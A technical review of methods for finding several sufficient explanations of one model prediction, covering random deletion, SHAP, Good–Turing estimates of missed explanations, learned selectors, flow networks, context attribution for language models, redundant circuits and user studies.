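One way to look for several explanations is to rerun LIME or SHAP and keep every different answer. Chockler and colleagues call this "clearly not a systematic approach". They attribute it to Biradar and colleagues, who they say hoped the methods' randomness would produce different explanations.

The attribution appears to be wrong. Biradar and colleagues say they used MARCO to list every abductive explanation, then calculated their scores from that list. They ran LIME and SHAP only for comparison.

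That comparison also shows that reruns don't fix errors caused by where LIME samples. Biradar and colleagues used a deliberately deceptive model of criminal risk scores. It based its predictions on race for ordinary inputs, but switched to harmless artificial features when an input looked unlike the real data, as many of LIME's altered copies do. In the version with two artificial features, LIME never ranked race among the top three for any test case, while the scores based on abductive explanations ranked it first in 84% to 92% of cases. More LIME runs would not have helped, because each would have drawn the same kind of altered copies.

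Chockler and colleagues' criticism of the practice itself is fair. The number of different lists is weak evidence of how many explanations exist, because poor sampling produces more lists, and better sampling removes most of them except where features are tied. An explanation made up of low-scoring features, such as {age, purpose}, may never appear. Reruns can still suggest candidates, and an analyst who already has several runs may as well test the top features from each. For the loan, this would soon find {credit} and {bank}.

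Once the analyst has confirmed {credit} and {bank}, they could find the third explanation by hiding both features and running SHAP again. Age and purpose would then each score 1/2, and the sufficiency test would show that both are needed. This is the disjoint search described earlier, with SHAP ordering the features, so it would still miss any explanation that shares a feature with one already found.

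The original runs already contained evidence of {age, purpose}. In about 17 of every 100 random orders, age and purpose come before both credit and bank, and are enough together to produce the approval. SHAP averages these cases into separate scores for age and purpose, so the scores no longer show that the two features appeared together.

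## Sampling whole subsets and estimating how many were missed

A search can keep age and purpose together by returning a whole subset from each random order and listing the different subsets it finds.

### Deleting features in random order

The deletion procedure described earlier does this if we shuffle the features before each run. It takes one check per feature, and each check can be a solver call or a single run of the model, depending on how we test sufficiency.

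*Beyond Explaining Predictions* describes the result as all the features whose removal could change the prediction, but this is true only relative to the features still present. Removing credit from the full loan application does not change the prediction, because the balance is still enough. But once the search has dropped bank and age, it has to keep credit.

For the loan, the search returns {age, purpose} only if it tests credit and bank before the other two, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders. In the other 20, it returns whichever of credit and bank it tests later. The probabilities are therefore 5/12 for {credit}, 5/12 for {bank} and 1/6 for {age, purpose}.

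If three results have probabilities p, q and r that add up to 1, the average number of runs needed to see all of them is

1/p + 1/q + 1/r − 1/(p + q) − 1/(p + r) − 1/(q + r) + 1.

For the loan, this is 7.2. The probability that ten runs all miss {age, purpose} is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. It takes 26 runs to bring that below 1%.

At four checks per run, 7.2 runs take about 29 checks, twice as many as exact enumeration needed. The gap widens when a prediction has more explanations. A German Credit prediction with 59 explanations, the average in the earlier experiments, would take at least 275 runs on average, or 5,500 checks, compared with about 750 for enumeration. But random deletion also works on black-box models, and its runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

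The search's main advantage over rerunning LIME or SHAP is that each run tests the subset it returns. If one run returns {credit} and the next returns {bank}, both are real alternatives under the chosen test. For the control rule, which requires both a good credit score and a good balance, every run returns {credit, bank}. The search also distinguishes the two lenders with identical Shapley values and RISE scores. It returns {job, savings} or {guarantor, property} for the first lender, and {job, guarantor} or {savings, property} for the second.

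Random deletion can also find explanations that share features. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) notes that SIS would find only one of {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} in the beer review discussed earlier. Random deletion returns each pair in half of its runs.

Most users of deletion want one small explanation, so they choose the deletion order carefully instead of shuffling. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) orders the pixels of handwritten digits by how sensitive the network's output is to each one, and reports that using the pixels' original order gives larger subsets. Shuffling gives more varied subsets, but somewhat larger ones.

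### The link to SHAP

Permutation sampling adds features in a random order, whereas deletion removes them. Suppose the output is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, as it is with a single baseline applicant. Suppose also that the output is 0 with no features visible and 1 with all of them, and that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. The output then changes exactly once in each order, when adding some feature i to the insufficient set T of features before it makes the set sufficient.

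Every sufficient subset of T ∪ {i} must contain i, because a sufficient subset without i would lie within T, and T would then be sufficient too. So T ∪ {i}, the set the sampler has reached, has at least one minimal sufficient subset, and every such subset contains i.

At this point permutation sampling adds 1 to the tally for i and starts a new order. It could obtain an explanation just by trying to remove the features of T one by one. Deletion in the reverse order drops everything that came after i, keeps i, and then reduces T in this way. Deletion takes about as many model runs as permutation sampling because it doesn't evaluate the smaller sets that are bound to be insufficient.

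The Shapley value of i is the probability that i completes a sufficient set, which is also the probability that i is the first feature kept in a deletion run. If q(S) is the probability that deletion returns the explanation S, then

φᵢ = the sum, over all S in M(x, f) that contain i, of q(S) × Pr(i is the first feature kept, given that the run returns S).

For the loan, credit gets all of the 5/12 from {credit}, and age and purpose each get half of the 1/6 from {age, purpose}. Under the second loan rule, deletion returns {bank} with probability 7/12, and {credit, age} and {credit, purpose} with probability 5/24 each. Credit gets 1/8 from each pair and the other feature gets 1/12, so the division is not always equal. Adding up these shares gives the correct Shapley values, but the totals don't show which features belonged together.

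By the formula, the Shapley value does in one sense aggregate abductive explanations, provided g is 1 exactly when a subset passes the strictest test. Biradar and colleagues write that it does not, and it does break one of their rules, that a feature's score should depend only on the explanations that contain it. If a model checks only the credit score, credit's Shapley value is 1. Under the original loan rule, {credit} is still the only explanation that contains credit, but the other two explanations lower credit's value to 5/12.

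*MinShap* (2026) scores a feature by its minimum contribution over all orders instead of its average. Under the paper's assumptions, a feature scores zero exactly when it adds nothing to all the others combined. This is useful for removing redundant features from a dataset, but not for finding alternative explanations. Each of the loan's four features adds nothing in at least one order, so all four would score zero.

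### When adding features destroys sufficiency

Under baseline and probability tests, adding features to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient, much as adding "not" to "great" reversed the label in the example from Weinbauer and colleagues. Both deletion and permutation sampling can then give wrong results.

Suppose a classifier calls the review "great, not bad" positive when "great" is the only visible word or when "not" and "bad" are both visible, and negative otherwise. The sufficient subsets are {great}, {not, bad} and the whole review. The search returns {not, bad} for all six deletion orders. To reach {great}, it would have to pass through {great, not} or {great, bad}, and both are negative.

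When permutation sampling adds the words in the order "great", "not", "bad", the output rises, falls and rises again. In the order "not", "great", "bad", adding "bad" makes the set sufficient, but the set contains the minimal sufficient subset {great}, which doesn't include "bad". The word that makes a set sufficient therefore no longer has to belong to every minimal sufficient subset of that set.

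Subsets returned by deletion are still sufficient, because the search has tested them. But a feature that was necessary when the search tested it may become unnecessary after later deletions, so the search should keep going through the remaining features until it can't drop any more. Even then, one returned subset may contain another, so an analyst should rule this out before counting them as two alternatives.

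### Why small subsets turn up more often

An explanation is out of the running as soon as the search deletes any of its features, so an explanation with more features is easier to lose. Suppose a prediction has one explanation with k features and m others that consist of one feature each, none of them shared. The search returns the larger explanation only if it tests all m single features first, which has probability

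1 / C(m + k, k).

For the loan, m and k are both 2, so the probability is 1/6. If both were 5, it would be 1/252, and even 100 runs would probably miss the larger explanation.

Deletion returns any explanation whose features come last in the order, so an explanation with k of the n features has a probability of at least 1/C(n, k). Every explanation will therefore appear eventually, but for one that contains ten of the 20 features in German Credit, the guaranteed probability is only 1 in 184,756.

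An analyst can counteract the bias by changing the order. After finding {credit} and {bank}, they could test those two features first, and the next run would certainly return {age, purpose}. Exact enumeration turns this idea into a complete method. But once earlier results influence later runs, the runs are no longer independent samples, and the following estimate does not apply.

### Estimating what the search has missed

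If many explanations have appeared in only one run, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* traces the idea to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who faced a similar problem while breaking Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Let f₁ be the number of explanations that have appeared exactly once in N independent runs. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run will return a new explanation is

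f₁ / N.

The missing mass is the probability that the next run returns an explanation not yet seen. An explanation that the search returns with probability p is still unseen after N runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to the missing mass. Its average contribution to the estimate f₁/N is slightly larger, p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, so the estimate is a little too high on average. For ten runs on the loan, the estimate averages 3.9%, while the missing mass averages 3.1%.

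For a single set of ten runs, though, the estimate is almost useless. If the runs have missed {age, purpose}, the next run has a 1 in 6 chance of finding it. But in 98% of such cases the estimate is zero, because {credit} and {bank} have each appeared more than once or one of them has appeared all ten times. If {age, purpose} has appeared once, the estimate is usually 10%, even though the list is almost certainly complete.

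According to *NOVA* (2026), the error shrinks slowly with more runs, roughly with the square root of their number. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) bounds how far the missing mass can exceed its average. At 95% confidence, the bound is 55 percentage points for ten runs and 5.5 for a thousand.

A small estimate can also be wrong by a large factor. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the ratio between the Good–Turing estimate and the true value may not approach 1 as the sample grows, unless the rare results follow a suitable pattern. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that the list is complete.

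The missing mass is the probability that the next run of a particular search returns a new explanation, not the share of explanations still to be found. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a good credit score, a good balance, or at least five of ten minor qualifications, and an applicant has all of these. The approval has 254 explanations, which are {credit}, {bank} and 252 sets of five minor qualifications. Random deletion returns one or the other of {credit} and {bank} in 68% of runs, and each of the other sets in 1 of 792.

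After 100 runs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new explanation averages 28%, which is almost exactly right. But about 222 of the 254 explanations, or 87%, are still missing. An analyst who took 28% as the share of explanations still missing would greatly overstate how complete the list was.

The same estimate works for any search that starts afresh each time, including repeated runs of MultEX with new random searchlights, but it then describes only the regions that this search tends to find. Some searches can also return subsets that fail the sufficiency test. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* handles this by counting only results of interest. Here, that means counting only sufficient subsets in f₁ while still dividing by all N runs.

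### Learned selectors

Random deletion starts over for every prediction. A learned selector is a neural network trained on many inputs, and it can then choose features for a new input almost instantly. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called L2X. Its selector gives every feature of an input a weight. During training, L2X uses the weights to sample up to k features, hides the rest, and trains a second network to predict the original model's output from the sampled features. L2X trains the two networks together, so the selector learns to pick features that help predict that output.

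L2X uses random subsets during training but does not sample when it explains a prediction. It picks the k features with the largest weights, so a trained selector always returns the same subset for a given input. Sampling at this stage would be easy, but training does not reward the selector for spreading its samples over all the alternatives. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector picks the subset of size k that best predicts the model's output. If several subsets are equally good, always choosing the same one scores as well as alternating between them.

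In the loan example with k = 1, {credit} and {bank} are equally good, so a selector can do just as well without ever picking {bank}. {age, purpose} cannot be selected because it has two features. With k = 2, all six pairs are sufficient, so L2X's objective does not favor {age, purpose} over {credit, bank}, which is not minimal.

*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) introduced a method that draws k features without repeats. L2X draws k features independently and discards repeats, so it can end up with fewer than k. The review "read the book forget the movie" has six words and k was ten, so L2X could have kept them all, but it left some out, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Xie and Ermon's method kept the whole review. Across a large set of film reviews, the share of predictions that stayed the same when the model saw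 only the selected words rose from 90.7% with L2X to 91.7% with their method.

This method still has only one weight per feature. To choose five features out of 20, it has 19 free parameters, while an unrestricted distribution over the 15,504 possible subsets would need 15,503. It cannot represent "job and savings, or guarantor and property". With equal weights, it draws each of the six possible pairs of these four features equally often, so only a third of its samples are correct explanations. Raising the weights of job and savings makes that pair more common but the other correct pair rarer.

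Two other selectors, INVASE and REAL-X, have a similar limitation. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that both fit into the same statistical framework as L2X but decide independently whether to keep each feature. If such a selector keeps credit half the time and bank half the time, a quarter of its samples contain both and a quarter contain neither. Training also penalises the number of features kept. For the loan, always keeping credit and never keeping bank incurs the same average penalty and never produces an insufficient subset, so training favours a single answer.

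Senetaire and colleagues also present a selector's output as the average of its samples, with one number per feature. Even a selector that alternated perfectly between {credit} and {bank} would then show 0.5 for each, and so would one that alternated between selecting both features and selecting neither.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object step by step and aims to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for tasks that need varied results, such as drug discovery, where chemists want many promising molecules and not just the one with the highest predicted score.

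The method treats the building process as a network of pipes. Each partly built object is a junction, each possible next step is a pipe, and each finished object lets out an amount of water equal to its reward. The method learns flows that make the water entering every junction equal the water leaving it. It samples each next step with probability proportional to the flow through that pipe. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the flows balance exactly, an object x with reward R(x) is sampled with probability R(x) divided by the sum of all rewards.

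Balancing the flows matters because the same object can often be built in several orders. A simpler sampler that treats each order as a separate object multiplies an object's probability by its number of orders, so it favours large objects. If the loan's three explanations have equal rewards and every other subset has almost no reward, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | {credit} | {bank} | {age, purpose} | Average runs to see all three |
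|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 7.2 |
| Sampler that counts each order separately | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 6.3 |
| Perfectly trained flow network | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.5 |

This reward requires checking whether each subset is minimal. Rewarding sufficiency alone would take less computation, but only three of the loan's 13 sufficient subsets are minimal. Adding a penalty for size brings back the bias towards small explanations. If each extra feature divides the reward by ten, even a perfect flow network produces {age, purpose} in only 3.8% of samples, far less often than random deletion does.

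*DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, or single nodes within them. Its GFlowExplainer starts from one node and adds neighbouring nodes. The reward is higher when the resulting subgraph reproduces the network's original prediction more closely, and a cap limits the subgraph's size. To explain the classification of a whole graph, a separate network first selects the most influential node as the starting point. Every sample from that start contains the selected node, so sampling from it cannot find an explanation that leaves that node out.

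Li and colleagues tested GFlowExplainer on six datasets by measuring how well it recovered a known pattern, such as a ring of nodes, that determined the label. It scored highest on five. Recovering one pattern is a different task from finding several alternatives. *XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that is designed to produce varied results, but these are new graphs that a model assigns to a given class, not parts of one input. Laird and colleagues note that there is no established way to evaluate methods of this kind.

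### The missing coverage test

A literature search found no test of whether learned selectors or flow networks recover several known explanations of one prediction. Chen and colleagues used artificial data with known important features, but each input had a single correct set. Xie and Ermon checked that their sampler reproduced a given distribution over pairs drawn from four items, which doesn't show that training would lead the sampler to the right distribution.

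In the closest test, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) switched off combinations of 24 internal units in a small network that predicts the characteristics of animals (*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*). For each of 36 tasks, they measured the network's performance with each of the 16.8 million combinations, which took nearly 100 GPU-hours in total. This gave them an exact distribution in which combinations with better performance had higher probability. They then trained a flow network to sample from that distribution, using about 1% of the computation.

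The samples matched the exact distribution closely but not perfectly. On three measures of agreement, the flow network's average fell within the range expected from sampling error alone for only 28%, 17% and 8% of the tasks.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem considered here. Nam and colleagues also found that dependencies between units accounted for less than 5% of the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, so the units acted almost independently. In a choice between {credit} and {bank}, whether one is included depends entirely on whether the other is. The combinations also concerned internal units and performance across 350 animals, rather than the input features behind one prediction.

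Researchers could run a more direct test with existing tools. Exact enumeration gives complete lists of explanations for boosted trees on German Credit, so they could run each sampler on the same predictions and measure what fraction of each list it finds. Random deletion would be the natural baseline, since it needs no training and gives every explanation some chance of being found.

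## Redundant evidence in language models

A language model often answers questions from documents that a search system has added to its prompt. These documents are called the context. Suppose the context has five passages, and the second and fourth both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The model answers 1932. It still answers 1932 if either passage is removed, because the other remains. The answer changes only if both are removed.

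Leave-one-out attribution scores each passage by how far the probability of the answer falls when we delete that passage alone. The second and fourth passages are each sufficient alone, so deleting one leaves the other, and both score about zero, the same as a passage on an unrelated subject. If adding passages to a sufficient set never changes the answer, deleting one passage can change the answer only if every sufficient set contains it. All four features of the loan application would likewise score zero.

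*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores at lower cost, but even a perfect approximation would give both passages zero.

### Removing passages at random

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to generated text and deletes many parts of the context at once. The features are parts of the context, usually sentences, and each of the 32 to 256 samples keeps each sentence with probability 1/2. For each sample, the method measures the probability p that the model gives to its original answer when it sees only the remaining sentences. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all samples equal weight. It fits the linear model with a penalty (LASSO) that sets most coefficients to zero.

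The penalty lets ContextCite use few samples. One example has 98 sentences, but 32 random subsets were enough because only two sentences mattered much. In tests with two language models on question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or outperformed leave-one-out and several other methods. The tests measured how far the answer's probability fell when the highest-scoring sources were deleted.

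Random deletion helps with duplicates because it sometimes removes all the copies together. Suppose m passages contain the same fact, any one of them is enough to produce the prediction, and nothing else affects it. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, which happens in 1 of every 2^(m−1) samples. The table gives each copy's score as a share of the total effect, ignoring the penalty.

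| Copies | Leave-one-out | Random deletion | Shapley value | Variance the linear model explains | Chance that 32 samples never delete every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 43% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 16% | 36% |

With two copies, ContextCite should give both a clearly positive score. With five, there is a 36% chance that the answer's probability stays the same in all 32 samples, in which case every copy scores zero. Even if the probability does change, the copies' coefficients are small, and the penalty may reduce them to zero.

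Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest testing its predictions on random subsets that were not used to fit it. For the duplicates above, this test would show a poor fit that worsens with every copy. But the fit would be just as poor if the answer needed all m passages, so the test couldn't distinguish the two cases.

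Their evidence that few sources matter doesn't account for redundant sources, which leave-one-out also misses. They count a source as relevant if deleting it alone changes the answer's probability by a factor of at least two, so neither passage about the bridge would count.

Later methods mostly try to reduce computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) computes scores from the model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. This method performed about as well as a linear model fitted to many random deletions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, measure how far the model's output probabilities shift when a sentence is missing, without fitting a linear model. An identical sentence elsewhere can therefore still hide the effect.

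### Tests with overlapping evidence

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether attribution methods can distinguish answers drawn from the context from answers drawn from the model's memory of its training data. For each question, they gave the model five retrieved passages and found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

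On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ContextCite with 64 random subsets separated the two groups no better than chance, scoring 0.507 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same answers, and between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Comparing the model's predictions at the exact word in dispute, with and without the whole context, scored about 0.79 on average.

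Abbas and colleagues believe that redundancy is the reason. After a deletion, the model can often produce the same value from another passage or from memory. Memory acts as an extra copy that deleting passages cannot remove. The model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of 425 answers, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. The experiment did not vary the number of copies, so it provides only indirect evidence about duplicates.

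An error in their first version is more direct evidence. They had changed the value in the text of each passage but not in its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might now have 2029 in its text. For 31% to 95% of the answers they had attributed to memory, depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory, because a single overlooked copy of the value had made answers from the context look like answers from memory.

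*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) defines a measure of how often masking a single location would miss a model's dependence on a fact in long documents with text and charts. Among questions the model answers correctly, the measure is the share that it still answers correctly when one known location of the fact is masked, but not when every location is masked. The masking experiment covers 157 facts.

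Benchmarks can also filter out questions with redundant evidence. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for attribution in documents, masks each part of a page, treats the part whose removal hurts the answer most as the correct source, and discards ambiguous cases. *One Fact, Many Places* traced a sample of the benchmark's questions back to the original dataset. DocAttriBench had kept 78 of 115 questions whose evidence appeared once (68%), but only 11 of 30 whose evidence had a copy (37%). A method that handles duplicates badly would therefore be penalized less on this benchmark than on the original questions.

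Shapley values share credit equally among copies. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared them with leave-one-out for choosing which sentences to keep in a prompt. In an example with duplicated supporting sentences, leave-one-out greatly undervalued the duplicates. The paper used both methods to explain a small network trained to score sets of sentences, not a language model's answers. On its ordinary benchmarks, leave-one-out could be faster and more accurate, since it has no sampling noise. Undervaluing duplicates matters more if search results repeat each other, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

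### Returning several sets of sentences

Even if a method gives both passages about the bridge a score of 1/2, the scores don't show whether the model needed one or both. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents a tool, BLIP, that returns sets of sentences instead of scores. BLIP counts a set as sufficient if the same model gives an equivalent answer from those sentences alone. A language model judges whether two answers are equivalent, so "2012" and "year 2012" match.

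Deleting sentences one at a time from a whole document works, but for scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In its simplest form, it adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again, then deletes sentences until it can't remove any more without losing that answer. On five datasets, the recommended version cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question, and the sentences it kept averaged 3% to 11% of the text.

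To find further sets, BLIP splits the document in half and asks the question using each half separately. It then splits the most promising part again. It stops splitting when it reaches a single block that gives the answer, or a larger part that gives the answer when neither of its halves does. It then reduces that part to a minimal set. Searching for up to five sets took only about 1.8 times as much computation as asking the original question.

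Lin and colleagues don't claim that BLIP finds every set. If either half of the text is enough by itself, the splitting search never reports a set that needs sentences from both halves. If a document stated the applicant's age on its first page, the purpose on its last and the credit score in between, this search could find {credit} and miss {age, purpose}.

A set can also be sufficient for the wrong reason. In one BLIP example, a user asks when a scientific paper was published. Two of the sets contain the paper's own date, but a third contains a reference to a different paper from the same year, which leads the model to the same answer without supporting it. Users of BLIP have to distinguish these sets themselves.

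The test is a baseline test that represents missing information by deleting sentences, so a sufficient set can stop being sufficient when sentences are added. Lin and colleagues added random sentences from the same document to minimal sets. The answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases on average, depending on the model.

They also state a weaker condition, which requires that every sufficient set can grow into the full text, one sentence at a time, without losing the answer. Under this condition, a set that passes the one-at-a-time removal check can still contain a smaller sufficient set, contrary to their claim. Suppose a text has sentences a, b, c and d, and only {a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and the full text give the answer. All of these sets meet the condition. {a, b, c} passes the removal check because none of its pairs is sufficient, yet it contains {a}. Their proof relies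 on {a} being able to grow through {a, b, c}, but here it can grow only through {a, d}.

### Backup components inside the network

Redundancy also occurs among a model's internal components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and layers of artificial neurons. A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that reproduces a behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the network. It is therefore a sufficient subset of the model rather than of the input.

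Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average performance over many inputs, such as all the sentences in a grammar task. The circuit therefore explains the model's behaviour across the task rather than a single prediction, and it may fail on a particular sentence even if its average error is low.

Suppose two attention heads each pass on the same name, and the later layers need it from only one of them. If we disable only one head, the output stays the same, so a method that scores components individually finds neither. A search that disables components in turn, and leaves each one off if the output doesn't change, drops the first of the two heads it tests and then has to keep the second.

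*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such relations between model components as logic gates. In an OR gate any one input component is enough, in an AND gate all of them are necessary, and in an adder gate each contributes part of the effect. Two kinds of experiment, noising and denoising, reveal different gates. Both start by running the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, such as a slightly altered sentence with a different correct answer. Noising then puts a component's output from the corrupted run into the normal run, and denoising does the reverse.

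| Gate | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| OR | no change | the behaviour returns |
| AND | the behaviour fails | no change |
| Adder | the effect weakens | part of the effect returns |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they miss backups. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that noising can fully recover AND and adder gates but not OR gates, while denoising can fully recover OR and adder gates but not AND gates. They therefore run both. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to adders. The two searches must be equally strict, or an adder connection that one of them drops will be mistaken for part of an AND or OR gate. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often linked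 different functions that were all necessary.

The same idea works for passages. Giving the model only the second passage about the bridge, and then only the fourth, shows that each is sufficient.

Testing components individually still misses some combinations. The analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, but the loan rule has an AND inside an OR. Changing any one of the applicant's four features leaves the approval intact, so noising identifies none of them. Restoring one feature at a time for the refused 18-year-old identifies credit and bank, since either leads to approval. Restoring age or purpose alone changes nothing, so both experiments miss {age, purpose}.

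OR gates also explain why repeated searches can return different circuits. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the smallest circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour contains every connection from the AND and adder gates but only one from each OR gate, which can be any of that gate's connections. A network with ten OR gates of two connections each would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits.

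One way to check whether a circuit is missing backups is to disable the same component in the circuit and in the full network. If the circuit contains only one of the two heads that pass on the name, disabling that head breaks the circuit, but the full network still works because it has the other head. A circuit is complete if it behaves like the full network under all such changes.

### Counting circuits in small networks

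In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's inner workings are identifiable, meaning that the usual criteria single out one explanation. They counted circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors on the validation data. They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits as a combination of logic gates that fitted its neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 per circuit, 45,543 in total.

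The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 when the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five. These are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped being significant beyond four functions.

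They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its final layers, which had three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits in this part. Each is also valid for the whole network when joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

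The 85 circuits correspond to the loan's 13 sufficient subsets rather than its three explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count every perfect circuit, including those with unnecessary components. The number of minimal circuits could be much smaller. Each circuit must also work for every input in the data, so it is sufficient for each input separately. A single prediction therefore has at least as many sufficient circuits as the whole behaviour.

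Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if their algorithms differ or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is too strict for claims about sufficiency, because two circuits in different places can both be sufficient, as {credit} and {bank} are. Such circuits conflict only if each is presented as the only way the network computes its answer. Interpretations that assign different logic gates to the same neuron are harder to reconcile.

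Choosing the circuit with the fewest components still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an alternative. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. That requirement would rule out a circuit that omits a backup. But a circuit that includes all the backups is no longer minimal, and a list of its components doesn't show which of them would have been enough alone.

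## Reporting several explanations to the people who use them

If the bank has found all three explanations of the loan approval, it still has to decide what to tell the applicant, and it has at least five options.

| Report | What the loan applicant sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One subset | {credit} | the two alternatives |
| Full list | {age, purpose}, {credit}, {bank} | nothing here, but some lists are too long to read |
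| Graph | sufficient subsets, and the model's output as each one loses features | any subsets left out to keep the graph small |
| Scores computed from the list | 1/2 for age and purpose, 1 for credit and bank | which features belong together |
| Spread over several SHAP runs | a range of scores and ranks for each feature | whether any set of features is sufficient |

### A graph of image regions

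Shitole and colleagues used beam search to find several sufficient regions in each image. They thought that showing all of these regions could overwhelm people, so they used a graph instead. The graph has three sufficient regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each branches into the smaller regions that result from removing one patch at a time, shown with the network's confidence for each. A branch ends once the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop between two levels suggests that the removed patch was important in that region, even if another region is sufficient without it.

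They tested the graph on 60 engineering students, randomly divided into three groups. One group used the graph, and the other two used heatmaps from two standard methods, I-GOS and Grad-CAM. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two copies with different parts hidden and chose the one the network was more likely to assign to its original class. They answered once without an explanation and again with one. In the graph group, clicking on a copy highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it.

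Participants who saw the graph got an average of 8.6 answers out of 10 right, compared with 5.4 for those who saw I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give an average of 5, so the heatmaps hardly helped. The graph group was also more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones, while the heatmap groups were about equally confident in both. But the graph took longer to interpret, which Shitole and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

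Another 40 participants tried two reduced versions. One group had the graph without the clickable highlighting, and the other had the highlighting but saw only the three sufficient regions. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the full version. Participants without the highlighting were slower, while those who saw only the three regions were faster. Participants who had the graph without highlighting still did significantly better than those who had either heatmap. Shitole and colleagues don't report this comparison for the three regions alone, so the study doesn't show that a plain list of sufficient subsets is better than a heatmap.

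The task also suited the graph. Participants had to predict how the network would respond to partly hidden images, and the graph, unlike a heatmap, showed them the network's confidence on other partly hidden versions of the same image. The results are good evidence that people can use the graph to make this kind of prediction, but weaker evidence that it would help them find a model's mistakes or contest a decision.

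### More recent user studies

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people several sufficient subsets for one prediction, but some have tested related kinds of explanation.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) compared how well sufficient conditions and attribution scores help people predict an image model's behaviour. People who saw sufficient conditions did 8.1% better on precision (how often their predictions were right) and 3.0% better on coverage (how often they felt able to make one). *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) gave people counterfactual explanations of a model that estimates house prices. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved understanding compared with a control group, but those that gave a single value did not. This is a reason to test ranges against single values, though it does not establish that ranges are better. For the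 loan, "any score above 700" covers far more cases than "a score of 710" and is no harder to read.

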